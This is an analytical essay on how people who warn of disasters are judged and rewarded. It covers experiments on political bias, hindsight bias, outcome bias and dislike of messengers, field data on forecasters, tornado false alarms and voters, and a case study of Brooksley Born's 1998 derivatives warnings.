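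Participants then saw 120 new shapes, and for each one they chose which of two sources to consult. There were four sources in total, so someone with no preference would have consulted each one 25% of the time. The researchers had promised a bonus for good performance. The first experiment had 97 participants at this stage, and the second, a replication with small changes, had 101.

| Source | Share of choices, first experiment | Share of choices, second experiment | Rated competence at shapes (0–100), first | Rated competence at shapes (0–100), second |
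|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, 80% accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Similar politics, 50% accurate | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Different politics, 80% accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Different politics, 50% accurate | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

Political agreement raised a source's rated competence by 9 to 13 points, while accuracy raised it by 4 to 7. In both experiments, participants rated a guesser who shared their politics as better at shapes than an accurate source who did not. In the first, they also consulted the guesser more often, with a *d* of 0.37. This measure is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The difference in consultation was smaller in the second experiment and could be due to chance.

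The political penalty was smaller once participants had consulted a source. In the first experiment, when a source they had chosen disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 58% of the time if it was accurate but politically different, and 57% of the time if it was a like-minded guesser. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, a warner from another party is less likely to get a hearing, but may be fairly persuasive to people who do listen.

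The effect is probably weaker among people in general, because participants could continue to the second stage only if they correctly identified which sources were more like them in at least 11 of 12 comparisons. That rule removed 57 of 154 people in the first experiment and 85 of 186 in the second, and left a group that had paid attention to politics. Each source also gave 20 scored answers about shapes in the first stage, a longer record than almost anyone who warns of a catastrophe will have. If 20 answers moved opinion by only a few points, one correct warning might move it even less, although a collapsed dam is much more memorable than an answer about a shape.

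Evidence on how people choose sources outside the laboratory is mixed. *Psychology of advisor choice*, another chapter of the same thesis, finds moderate evidence that people seek out sources likely to agree with them. It finds poor evidence that they avoid sources likely to disagree, and that evidence weakens as the tasks become more realistic. Unlike shapes, remedies for disasters are often political. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a study of how the American public evaluates scientists, treats it as well established that people judge experts by whether the experts' findings fit their own policy views, and investigates whether moral conviction changes this. An engineer who asks for public money for drains has taken a position that some voters will associate with their political opponents.

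### Whether the disaster makes the warning look obvious

Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in 1975. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes how he gave readers short accounts of historical events, told some of them how the event had ended, and asked how likely that ending had been. Knowing the ending made it seem more likely, even when the ending he reported was false, and changed which details of the account seemed relevant. Readers were largely unaware of these effects. In two further experiments, people who knew the outcome overestimated what they would have known without being told it, and what other people had known.

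These findings have opposite implications for Holt. After the collapse, people will think that it had been likely, so her article will look sound and the damp soil she mentioned will look like important evidence. They will also tend to think that they would have seen it coming, and that other engineers did, so her foresight will look ordinary.

The effect on her credit can be large. When people who are not discerning warn only 2% of the time, as in the earlier example, one correct warning raises the chance that the warner is discerning from 20% to 91%. Now suppose an observer who knows about the collapse imagines that ordinary engineers would have warned of it 40% of the time. The same warning then raises the chance to only 33%. The observer accepts that Holt was right but learns little about her. Some people who think everyone knew will ask why only Holt said so in public, and may credit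 her with courage rather than discernment. That would help her more as a witness against the ministry than as an adviser on levees.

The strength of hindsight bias in this kind of task is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, with 890 participants and a *d* of 0.60, but the other two attempts failed. Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the judgements of people who knew the outcome and those who did not. Pooling all the comparisons gave a *d* of only 0.12. The third attempt reports its result in nearly the same words and also studied depressive symptoms, so the two failures may come from one project.

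Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff with 608 people, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a *d* of 0.40. In this experiment the bias affected judgements about the future, since something that has happened once seems more likely to happen again. This complicates any test of deference, because after one dam has failed, the ministry may take Holt's warning about the levees more seriously only because failures of that kind now seem more likely. It might respond the same way to a warning from an engineer it had never heard of.

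Hindsight bias also has several parts, which can move in different directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated an event before and after they learned how it turned out. Afterwards they remembered their expectations as about 7 points closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome about 13 points less foreseeable and 9 points less inevitable than before. People can apparently overestimate how much they had expected an event, which reduces the credit they give a warner, while also judging it less foreseeable, which increases that credit.

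Hindsight bias may also depend on how surprising an event is. In a small follow-up to *Hindsight Bias Around the World*, 35 people in China and 20 in Germany rated how surprising the study's items were, and only the less surprising ones had produced the bias. If disasters work the same way, someone who foresaw a very surprising event would keep more of the credit than someone who warned of a familiar danger such as a flood.

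### Judging a decision by its result

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision as better when it turned out well, even if the decision-maker could not have known the outcome. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave 20 undergraduates 15 medical cases that differed only in who made the decision and whether the treatment worked. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment with 692 people recruited online, showing each person only one version so that nobody could compare versions.

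All participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either he or his physician decided to go ahead, and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When the operation succeeded, the average rating was about 1.8, whether the patient or the physician had decided. When it failed, the average was 0.90 for the patient's decision and 0.45 for the physician's. The effect of the outcome on ratings (*d*) was between 0.77 and 1.1, well above the 0.21 to 0.53 of the original experiment.

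Most participants did not regard this as a mistake. When asked whether they should take the outcome into account, their average answers were above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the minority who said outcomes should not count still rated successful decisions higher (*d* = 0.64).

Holt's estimate of one in five was just as reasonable when she published it whether or not the dam later fell. These results suggest that if it did fall, people will think much better of her decision to publish and worse of the official who filed her article away. Outcome bias therefore works in her favour after a disaster, while the belief that everyone knew works against her. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger, because they measure different things on different scales.

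Outcome bias also implies that warners lose some standing after a false alarm, even a justified one. Still, participants gave the failed operation a positive average rating. They knew the risk was 8% and could see that the decision had been defensible. A warner who publishes a probability and the reasons for it may be partly protected in the same way, which would fit Tenney and colleagues' findings on uncertain witnesses.

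### Dislike of people who bring bad news

People may also like Holt less because her message was bad news. In *Shooting the Messenger*, John, Blunden and Liu (2019) report eleven experiments in which people liked the bearers of bad news less, even when the bearers had nothing to do with it. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won an extra $2, and a colleague read out the result. Participants who lost found the colleague less likeable than those who won did.

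In another experiment, participants imagined a hospital visit with two nurses, one who gave them a biopsy result and one who booked their next appointment. When the result was cancer, participants found only the first nurse less likeable. The researchers also showed that this dislike differs from what people feel when they hear something they disagree with.

People disliked the messenger more when the news was unexpected or seemed unfair. *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes a scenario in which an airline employee announces a three-hour delay. Participants liked the employee least when they learned that another plane had taken their flight's departure slot. People also tended to suspect the messenger's motives. In one study, they could win 50 cents by guessing whether the next day's main *Wall Street Journal* headline would have an odd or even number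 of words. Those who guessed wrong thought the researcher who told them so had hoped they would guess wrong. When participants learned that a messenger meant well, they disliked the messenger less.

Those messengers were innocent and their news was certain, whereas a warner chooses to speak, may be wrong, and sometimes has a stake in the outcome. People have a real reason to suspect an investor who has bet on a bank's failure, or an engineer who sells drains, of the motive that participants only imagined in the messengers. Warners without such a stake would do well to say so early.

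People would start to dislike Holt when she publishes, long before the collapse. Afterwards she has to deliver a second piece of bad news, that the collapse was preventable. Most of the eleven experiments measured liking, though one found that people also judged bearers of bad news to be less competent. Liking probably matters more to a minister choosing someone to work with every week than to a journalist who needs a quotation, which is another reason why people who gave warnings may be appointed to office less often than they get attention.

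### From strangers in short tasks to public figures after a disaster

The people being judged in these experiments start with no reputation. Real warners have employers, allies, old quarrels and sometimes a political party, and much of their audience has an opinion of them before anything happens. Participants read about a witness for the first time during the experiment, and none of the experiments gives them a past decision to defend in public. They can therefore change their minds about the witness more easily than an official who rejected Holt's advice in writing, who would have to admit a mistake.

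Feedback is also much faster and more plentiful in the laboratory. Participants in the study by Marks and colleagues learned within seconds whether a source was right about a shape, and nobody in the experiments had to decide whether a prediction had come true. After a dam collapses, an inquiry may take years to establish whose account of the cause was right.

Participants in these experiments had a few dollars or an imaginary operation at stake. Grief and anger after a real disaster could make people more willing to listen to whoever warned them, or more eager to find someone to blame, and small bets on shapes cannot show which. The experimenters also chose the two witnesses or four sources that participants judged. After a disaster, editors and committee staff choose whom to hear from among hundreds of possible experts, and they may not use the same criteria as laypeople.

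A search of studies from 2023 to 2026 found no experiment that showed people a forecaster's full record, including misses, and then measured how much they trusted the forecaster's warning about a new danger.

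## Field data on forecasters, voters and congressional hearings

Few researchers have collected both the full records of real forecasters and evidence of how much attention those forecasters received. In the best-known attempt, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting predictions from professional commentators on politics and economics.

### Famous experts and accurate ones

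Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, and asked them about matters inside and outside their own fields, according to WNYC's *The Guessing Game*. The total was 82,361 questions, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that he began in the mid-1980s, before Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union.

For each question, the expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely each seemed, as Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*. The outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or that economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

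Tetlock's experts scored well if they gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't. A common rule of this kind squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast of a coup that never comes scores 0.81, while a 60% forecast scores 0.36. The experts had to answer even when they had nothing alarming to say, so their dull forecasts counted as much as their dramatic ones. This avoids the main difficulty in judging warners by what they choose to publish.

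When the experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time, and the Journal of Accountancy compares their overall accuracy to that of monkeys throwing darts. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes Louis Menand, who wrote in a review of Tetlock's book that accuracy fell as experts' self-confidence and renown rose and, beyond a certain point, as their knowledge deepened.

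Tetlock puts the finding about fame more cautiously in *The Problem with Punditry*, in The Jerusalem Post. He writes that some people expect media competition to weed out bad forecasters, while sceptics think fame might go with lower accuracy. He says his results suggest that the sceptics are "closer to the truth".

These accounts give the direction of the relation between fame and accuracy but not its size. If the correlation were −0.1, fame would account for only 1% of the variation in accuracy, and an editor who ignored it would lose almost no accuracy. At −0.5 it would account for 25%, and the editor should avoid famous experts. Tetlock's wording fits a weak relation better than a strong one. Even a weak negative correlation would count against the view that the press rewards good judgement, since that would require a clearly positive one.

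The relation has several possible explanations, which have different implications for people who give warnings. Tetlock emphasises how producers choose guests. He imagines a programme choosing between an expert who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia and one who thinks that things will probably stay as they are. The programme will invite the first, although people tend to overestimate short-term change. On this account, experts get attention for their style of speaking, and their accuracy matters little.

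A way of thinking could also make a forecaster both famous and wrong. Tetlock borrows an old distinction between the fox, who knows many things, and the hedgehog, who knows one big thing. His hedgehogs fit every event into a single idea, which makes them enthusiastic, easy to follow and good on television, but poor at forecasting. He counts both environmental doomsters and technological optimists among them. A person who has warned of one catastrophe for decades could easily be a hedgehog, but may also have kept returning to that danger because it is their job.

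Fame may make forecasts worse, because an expert who notices that strident claims bring more invitations has a reason to keep making them. If so, the attention Holt gets after the collapse could make her later warnings less reliable than the one that made her famous.

Finally, some experts may be famous because they once correctly predicted a surprising event, though people who make such predictions may be poor forecasters in general. We can't determine from Tetlock's data how common this is, because the data compare experts with one another and don't track each expert's reputation after a success. The data also concern attention and, to a lesser extent, access, because some of his experts advised governments.

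Some people forecast well. In 2011 a US intelligence research agency began much larger forecasting tournaments, in which Tetlock's group took part. He says the results suggested that it is possible to spot and cultivate forecasting talent. Long records of scored predictions can therefore identify good judges, but the press seldom has such records.

### Why someone who called a rare event may forecast badly

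Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, explain why a surprising success can be a sign of poor judgment. In their model, some forecasters react to weak evidence in proportion to its strength, while others overreact. Those who overreact make more extreme predictions, so they make up a disproportionate share of the forecasters who correctly predict an extreme event.

In an invented example, interest rates jump in 20 of 1,000 quarters. A worrying signal comes before 12 of those jumps, but also before 147 of the 980 ordinary quarters. Two forecasters see the same signals. The careful one knows that a jump follows only 12 of the 159 signals, or about 8%, so she always forecasts an ordinary quarter and is wrong 20 times. The other overreacts, forecasting a jump after every signal, and is wrong 155 times, with 147 false alarms and 8 jumps that came without a signal. Yet after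 each of the 12 jumps that followed a signal, only the forecaster who overreacts can claim to have predicted it.

The result depends on the signal being weak. If the signal appeared in only 5 ordinary quarters, a jump would follow 12 signals out of 17. The careful forecaster would then predict a jump too, and having predicted one would not count against anyone. So it helps to know what evidence a warner had at the time. A reading from a pressure gauge under a spillway may be a strong signal, while a general feeling that the economy has grown too fast is probably a weak one.

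Denrell and Fang tested the model in two laboratory experiments and on professional economists' forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. The results of all three tests agreed with the model. *That Guy Who Called the Big One* describes the survey analysis, which used forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005. Denrell and Fang called a forecast extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The analyst with the largest number and highest proportion of accurate extreme forecasts had by far the worst record.

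*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013), an interview about the work, reports that an analyst with six unusual hits had forecasts that missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. The most accurate forecasters stayed closest to conventional wisdom. Denrell said that people still saw contrarians with one or two big successes as the real sages of the market, but the survey contains only forecasts, so it can't test that claim about reputations.

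Three years is a short period, as a writer on the markets blog Daily Speculations objected, adding that the measure of accuracy was one they had never seen before. The United States also had neither a recession nor a banking crisis between mid-2002 and mid-2005, so a pessimist who predicted the 2008 crisis too early would have looked simply wrong. The bar for an extreme forecast was also low. If economists expected an interest rate of 2% on average, a forecast of 1.6% or 2.4% would count as extreme, though neither is a forecast of disaster.

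The economists also had to forecast every time the survey came round, so the result applies best to people who warn often.

### Whether average accuracy is the right test for disasters

Denrell and Fang define good judgement as average accuracy over a wide range of forecasts. That measure suits a bank that uses interest-rate forecasts every quarter, but it can mislead when an event is rare and failing to predict it does serious harm. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Rare and severe event forecast verification*, trace the problem to 1884 and the American tornado predictions of a forecaster named Finley.

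| | Tornado came | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley predicted a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley predicted none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. Never predicting a tornado would have been more accurate, at 98.2%. But a tornado followed 28% of Finley's warnings, while tornadoes occurred in fewer than 2% of all cases, so a farmer who heard a warning had good reason to look at the sky. Ebert and Milne call for measures that distinguish skill from merely being right often.

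The overreacting forecaster in the example above has some skill in this sense. When she predicts a jump, its probability rises from 2% to about 8%, but she presents it as certain. An official who knew this could discount her warnings and still use them, for example to decide which dams to inspect. Denrell and Fang's result is a good reason to doubt that someone who called one rare event will forecast ordinary events well, but a weaker reason to ignore that person's next warning, especially if it is easy to check.

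### What false alarms cost

Finley's 72 false alarms would harm him if people stopped listening. Economists have looked for this effect in modern tornado warnings, which the US National Weather Service issues in large numbers and checks afterwards. In 2008, three in four were false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, noted that theory and intuition both predict a weaker response after false alarms, but that researchers had found little evidence of one. They used regional differences in false alarms to study casualties from 1986 onwards.

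Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the typical difference between a place and the average, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that this was a reason to issue fewer false alarms. By 2017 forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover.

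Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and didn't observe anyone ignoring a siren, so their evidence is indirect. Places with many false alarms might have storms that are harder to forecast and also deadlier for other reasons, although the analysis allowed for some differences between tornadoes. Later research on how people respond is mixed. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. For example, a resident may think a warning was right if a tornado touched down in the next town.

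The same two economists had found earlier that warnings saved the most lives when they came 10 to 15 minutes ahead. Longer notice saved fewer, possibly because people decide that a warning was false if nothing happens soon. People who put warnings on record usually ask for patience over years. If the public treats a warning about a dam similarly, Holt's "within ten years" could look like a false alarm after two or three, long before anyone could fairly judge it.

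False alarms also affect a warning service differently from a single warner. The Weather Service loses only some of the public's deference, because it keeps its office and legal duties however many alarms prove false. Holt has no office to protect her, and a few false alarms could end her access altogether. But a columnist who predicts crashes that never come may lose little, if Tetlock is right about what producers want. False alarms probably do the most damage to a warner's standing with audiences that keep a record, such as a professional society or a ministry's technical staff.

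### Who testifies after a disaster

Congressional hearings provide the best field data on access, because the record names every witness. In *After Disaster*, Birkland used these records to study earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the kinds of witnesses varied with the type of event. Scientists and engineers were prominent at hearings on earthquakes, where they discussed how to reduce damage from the next one. Hearings on hurricanes relied much more on public officials and were mainly about relief. At hearings on oil spills and nuclear power, industry witnesses opposed environmentalists or critics of the technology.

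Hurricanes are at least as predictable as earthquakes, so the difference can't be because experts foresaw one and not the other. Organisation is a better explanation. Earthquake specialists belonged to a profession with regular contacts in Congress and, from 1977, had a federal programme to support, whereas hurricane specialists had no comparable group pressing for measures to reduce damage. If Birkland is right, a warner's access depends heavily on whether colleagues already have contacts in government, and an engineer whose professional society briefs a committee every year can be easier to invite than one who made a better prediction but has no such society.

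Access did not consistently lead to legislation. The Exxon Valdez spill broke a deadlock in Congress. After the Three Mile Island accident, much of the change came through new rules from the nuclear regulator, and the industry's opponents did not get the end to nuclear power that many of them wanted. Earthquake specialists already had a programme that Congress renewed from time to time, so an earthquake helped them continue and extend it. Birkland notes in *Lessons of Disaster* that professionals know about the earthquake threat outside California, but the public is much less aware of it. Witnesses can therefore keep a danger on a committee's agenda for years without creating wider demand for action.

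Birkland sorted witnesses by the interest they represented, so his counts don't measure how much authority a correct warning adds. Measuring that would require matching each witness with what they had published before the event, which is feasible because both the hearings and the publications are public.

### What voters reward

Holt's drains need money as well as attention, and elected officials decide how much to spend. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined whether voters give officials a reason to spend it. They compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 US counties with federal disaster spending in each county during the three years before each vote. They counted payments after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, as relief, and flood defences, firefighter training and hurricane planning as preparedness.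 The analysis accounted for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending a year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Effect on the vote for the president's party | Higher: about 0.8 percentage points when spending rises from $1 to $10 a person | None they could detect |
| Effect on later disaster damage | None they could detect | About $7 less damage per $1 within one four-year cycle, and about $15 less in the long run |
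| Response to recent damage in the county | Rises | None they could detect |

By their estimate, about $27,000 of relief spending won the president's party one extra vote, while preparedness spending won none. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not shared benefits such as debris clearing. Nearly all preparedness spending pays for shared benefits, such as drains under a spillway.

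Healy and Malhotra tested other explanations for why voters ignored preparedness projects. Voters ignored them even when a president started and finished them within one term, so confusion about who deserved the credit doesn't seem to be the reason. Larger projects won no more votes than small ones. Healy and Malhotra could not measure news coverage, and preparedness spending was so small, at roughly a dollar a person in each election cycle, that many voters may never have heard of it. The $15 estimate is an average for the projects the government chose, which were probably among the most urgent, so further spending might save less per dollar.

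Healy and Malhotra did not study appointments, but their findings on how people vote suggest that a president may be reluctant to give a post to someone who warned of a disaster. That person will ask for spending on prevention, which wins no votes and whose success goes unseen. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the agency had moved towards relief partly because critics of its work after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had concentrated on its failures to help victims. An agency criticised in this way needs someone who can deliver food and cheques quickly, and a person who foresaw the hurricane may have no experience of that.

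Voters' indifference to preparedness may be changeable. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports on a later study, which found that people opposed this spending less because they lacked experience of disasters than because they lacked information about its advantages over relief. People who issue warnings can supply that information. Project Impact, a grant programme, gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses and residents. In those counties the Democrats, who then held the presidency, gained 1.9 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could explain this.

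The last row of the table is the most discouraging for warners, because damage in a county did not reliably bring it more money for preparedness. Only very prominent disasters seem to have done so, and Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is the main example. In January 2005 experts had called flooding in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" because of its weak levees, but large-scale action came only after Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, $3 billion of it for levees in the Central Valley. Supporters cited Katrina in their ballot argument. The Californian experts thus got the spending on levees after a flood two thousand miles away, although the one they had warned of had not happened.

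Such support can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Something similar had happened after Hurricane Betsy, which led the federal government to expand its work on the city's levees in 1965. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck.

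## The financial crisis of 2008: Brooksley Born and others who warned

Brooksley Born, a Washington lawyer, warned about one part of the financial system ten years before the system nearly collapsed in 2008. Her gains are easier to trace than those of most people who warn of disasters, because she and her opponents made their arguments in official documents and testimony, and Congress later regulated most of the things she had asked about.

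### The dispute over derivatives, 1996 to 2000

A *derivative* is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of wheat. A company with a variable-rate loan can use a *swap*, one kind of derivative, to exchange its changing interest payments for fixed ones. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, where a *clearing house* stands between buyer and seller and covers the loss if either fails to pay. Others are *over-the-counter*, meaning that two parties make the contract privately and each bears the risk that the other will default.

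Born led the derivatives practice of a large law firm before becoming chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the small federal agency that oversees futures and options, in 1996. The agency had exempted many over-the-counter contracts from most of its rules in 1993, and the market then grew quickly. According to the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), the main types of contract had a notional value of $28.7 trillion in mid-1997, about two and a half times as much as at the end of 1994. Notional value is the sum used to calculate the parties' payments, and it overstates what they could lose. The market value of the same contracts was about $860 billion.

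Regulators knew little about who owed what to whom. In *Brooksley Born*, an August 2009 Frontline interview, Born said that dealers had no duty to report their trades to her agency, and that it learned of fraud at one dealer, Bankers Trust, only when customers sued. She considered ignoring the market, or taking action against the largest banks for breaking the terms of the 1993 exemption. Instead she decided to publish a "concept release", in which an agency asks for comments before deciding whether to propose any rules.

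The other financial regulators tried to stop Born at a meeting on 21 April 1998. By her account in Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss*, Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, told her that her agency had no jurisdiction. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that merely asking about the market would drive business abroad. According to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, reportedly told her by telephone that thirteen bankers in his office expected the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead.

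Born issued the release on 7 May. The same day, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) expressed "grave concerns" about it in *Joint Statement by Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin*. Arthur Levitt chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. The three men questioned her agency's jurisdiction, said the release might create legal uncertainty, and offered to seek legislation.

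The worry about legal uncertainty had some basis. Futures contracts traded off an exchange were illegal unless they fell within an exemption. If a regulator treated a swap as a future outside the exemption, the losing party might refuse to pay. Born replied that the release did not change existing contracts and that any new restriction would apply only to later ones. But she also told senators in July, in her *Testimony of Brooksley Born Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (1998), that some swaps had become standardised, and that futures and options outside the exemptions broke the law. A bank holding such contracts had reason to dislike her raising the question of whether they were legal. Her opponents had less support for their claim that the release had disrupted the market. According to Born, officials from all three agencies had been unable to give a House committee any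 evidence of disruption.

In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund for wealthy clients, nearly defaulted on derivatives with a reported notional value of $1.25 trillion, as much as 1,300 times its remaining capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue in which the fund's creditors put in about $3.6 billion. On 1 October Born told the House banking committee, in testimony for the CFTC (1998), that the episode should be a "wakeup call". Weeks later Congress barred her agency from making new rules on swaps until the end of March 1999.

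Born turned down a second term as chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and left in June 1999. A working group of the main financial regulators then advised Congress that the over-the-counter derivatives market needed no further regulation. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which took away the commission's power over that market. By June 2008 the market's notional value had reached $672.6 trillion, more than seven times its size when the law passed.

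### What Born had and had not predicted

In the concept release, the CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and asked 75 questions, some of them about loosening its rules. The release described the market's growth and some large past losses, which were signs of a possible problem, but Born did not include a forecast.

Born's July testimony was mostly a defence of her agency's powers. She said that if a crisis came after Congress had restricted the agency, its "hands would be tied". Her testimony's most definite forecast was a quotation from Greenspan, who had told a House committee the week before that he had "no doubt" derivatives losses would "mushroom" in the next significant downturn. He and Born disagreed mainly about whether regulators should act beforehand, and much less about whether losses would come. If authority came only from making a correct forecast, Greenspan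 would therefore deserve some too.

Born gave a proper warning on 1 October. She said that unlimited borrowing in this market might "pose grave dangers to our economy", and that nobody knew whether other funds were in the same position as Long-Term Capital Management. She also said that traders hid their positions, borrowed far too much, and dealt with lenders who didn't know how much the traders owed others. Her warning thus named a kind of event and a cause, but it gave no date or probability and didn't specify what would show she was wrong.

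The mechanism fits part of what happened in 2008. The insurer AIG had sold $79 billion of *credit default swaps*, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, on risky mortgage securities. It had set aside no reserves for them, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion to its rescue. The web of contracts between large firms, which no regulator could see, also added to the panic. But credit default swaps made up under a tenth of the over-the-counter market before the crash, according to estimates in Stanford Magazine, and banks wrote very few of them on mortgages in 1998. Born's warnings that year did not address house prices or reckless mortgage lending, which set off the crisis.

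Born claims less foresight for herself than her admirers do. She told Frontline that she "did not foresee then the kind of pervasive and enormous collapse" that came. This was partly because the market was still much smaller, and partly because she learned only from Long-Term Capital Management how far one firm's failure could spread. She wrote in *Foreword* (2011), an introduction to a law review symposium, that a later official inquiry had shown how deregulation went well beyond derivatives. Her warning is still good evidence of judgement, since she knew the field well and did not habitually predict disaster.

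The crisis at Long-Term Capital Management almost immediately confirmed Born's concerns, but it gained her nothing. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Brooksley Born, Finally on the Record* (2009), committee chairman Jim Leach told her she was welcome "to claim some vindication". She declined, and Congress then restricted what her agency could do. Born believes that the rescue removed the pressure, because the banks took the losses and then told Congress that the episode was an anomaly. In Birkland's terms, the episode was a potential focusing event that never became an actual one. Because the public had lost nothing, people could interpret it as proof of either the danger or the market's ability to deal with it.

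### Born's gains after the crash

Soon after the crisis, in 2009, magazines, newspapers and a television documentary told Born's story, and the John F. Kennedy Library Foundation gave her its Profile in Courage Award. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Brooksley Born*, she received it for urging federal oversight of the market, and the award goes to public servants who make decisions of conscience regardless of the personal consequences. It therefore honours her courage more than her foresight.

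Born's former opponents differed in how much they conceded. Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that the crisis had exposed a "flaw" in his ideology. Levitt said that regulators should have considered the implications of the growing market, and Frontline's interviewer told Born that Levitt had said on camera that she was right. Rubin said that he had favoured closer scrutiny at the time but thought it politically impossible. His account implies that he had seen the problem too, in which case Born deserves credit for persistence but little for insight.

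Besides being invited to testify, Born served from mid-2009 to February 2011 as one of the ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to find the causes of the crisis. The Commission held nineteen days of public hearings and interviewed more than 700 witnesses. According to City Journal's *Deriving the Truth*, Born used her time with Goldman Sachs's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, to ask about inadequately regulated derivatives. The Commission concluded that these contracts had contributed significantly to the crisis and called the 2000 law "a key turning point".

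Born helped to write that conclusion, so it doesn't independently confirm that she was right. The Commission's six Democratic appointees, including Born, voted for the report, and its four Republican appointees dissented. Some of the dissenters put much more weight on other causes, such as government housing policy. Born's seat on the Commission could not have given her influence over the main reform, because the Commission reported in January 2011, six months after the reform became law.

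Stanford Magazine reported that Born had no formal role in the Obama administration while it was planning its reforms. Summers was directing the president's National Economic Council. The president nominated Gary Gensler, who had been one of Rubin's aides at the Treasury, to Born's old job. According to Born's aide Michael Greenberger, Gensler answered "Welcome to the club" when her staff asked him during the 1998 dispute for help in reaching the Treasury's top lawyer, who would not come to the phone.

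Born may not have wanted a post. She was 68, had retired from her law firm several years before, and had declined another term in 1999. But the appointments suggest how governments can pass over people who were right. People who win an argument inside an administration tend to stay, be promoted and gain experience that the next administration wants, while those who lose it are more likely to leave. A president who hires on experience will then appoint many people from the winning side, even if events have since proved them wrong.

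Gensler changed policy despite having been on the side opposing Born. In July 2010, as CFTC chairman, he testified that derivatives had "played a central role" in the crisis, and he welcomed the legislation then before Congress (*Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*). Born now had a powerful advocate for her cause but had gained no power herself.

### How far the new derivatives rules trace to Born

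The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 reorganised US financial regulation and gave the CFTC authority over most of the swaps market. Cantrell Dumas of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, describes the Act's main provisions in *The CFTC's Role in Financial Stability from Deregulation to Reform* (2025). These provisions resemble the subjects of the 1998 release and the reforms that Born called for in 2009.

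| Subject | What the CFTC asked in 1998 | What Born wanted in 2009 | What Dodd-Frank did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing houses | Should it permit them for swaps, and under what oversight? | A regulated clearing house for as many contracts as possible | Required them for many swaps |
| Shared trading platforms | Should it permit them for swaps? | Regulated exchanges for as many contracts as possible | Required open platforms for many swaps |
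| Records and reports | Should it require any? | Strong federal regulation of whatever stayed off the exchanges | Required detailed reporting of swaps |
| Dealers' capital | Do dealers need a minimum? | The same | Let the CFTC require enough to cover potential losses |
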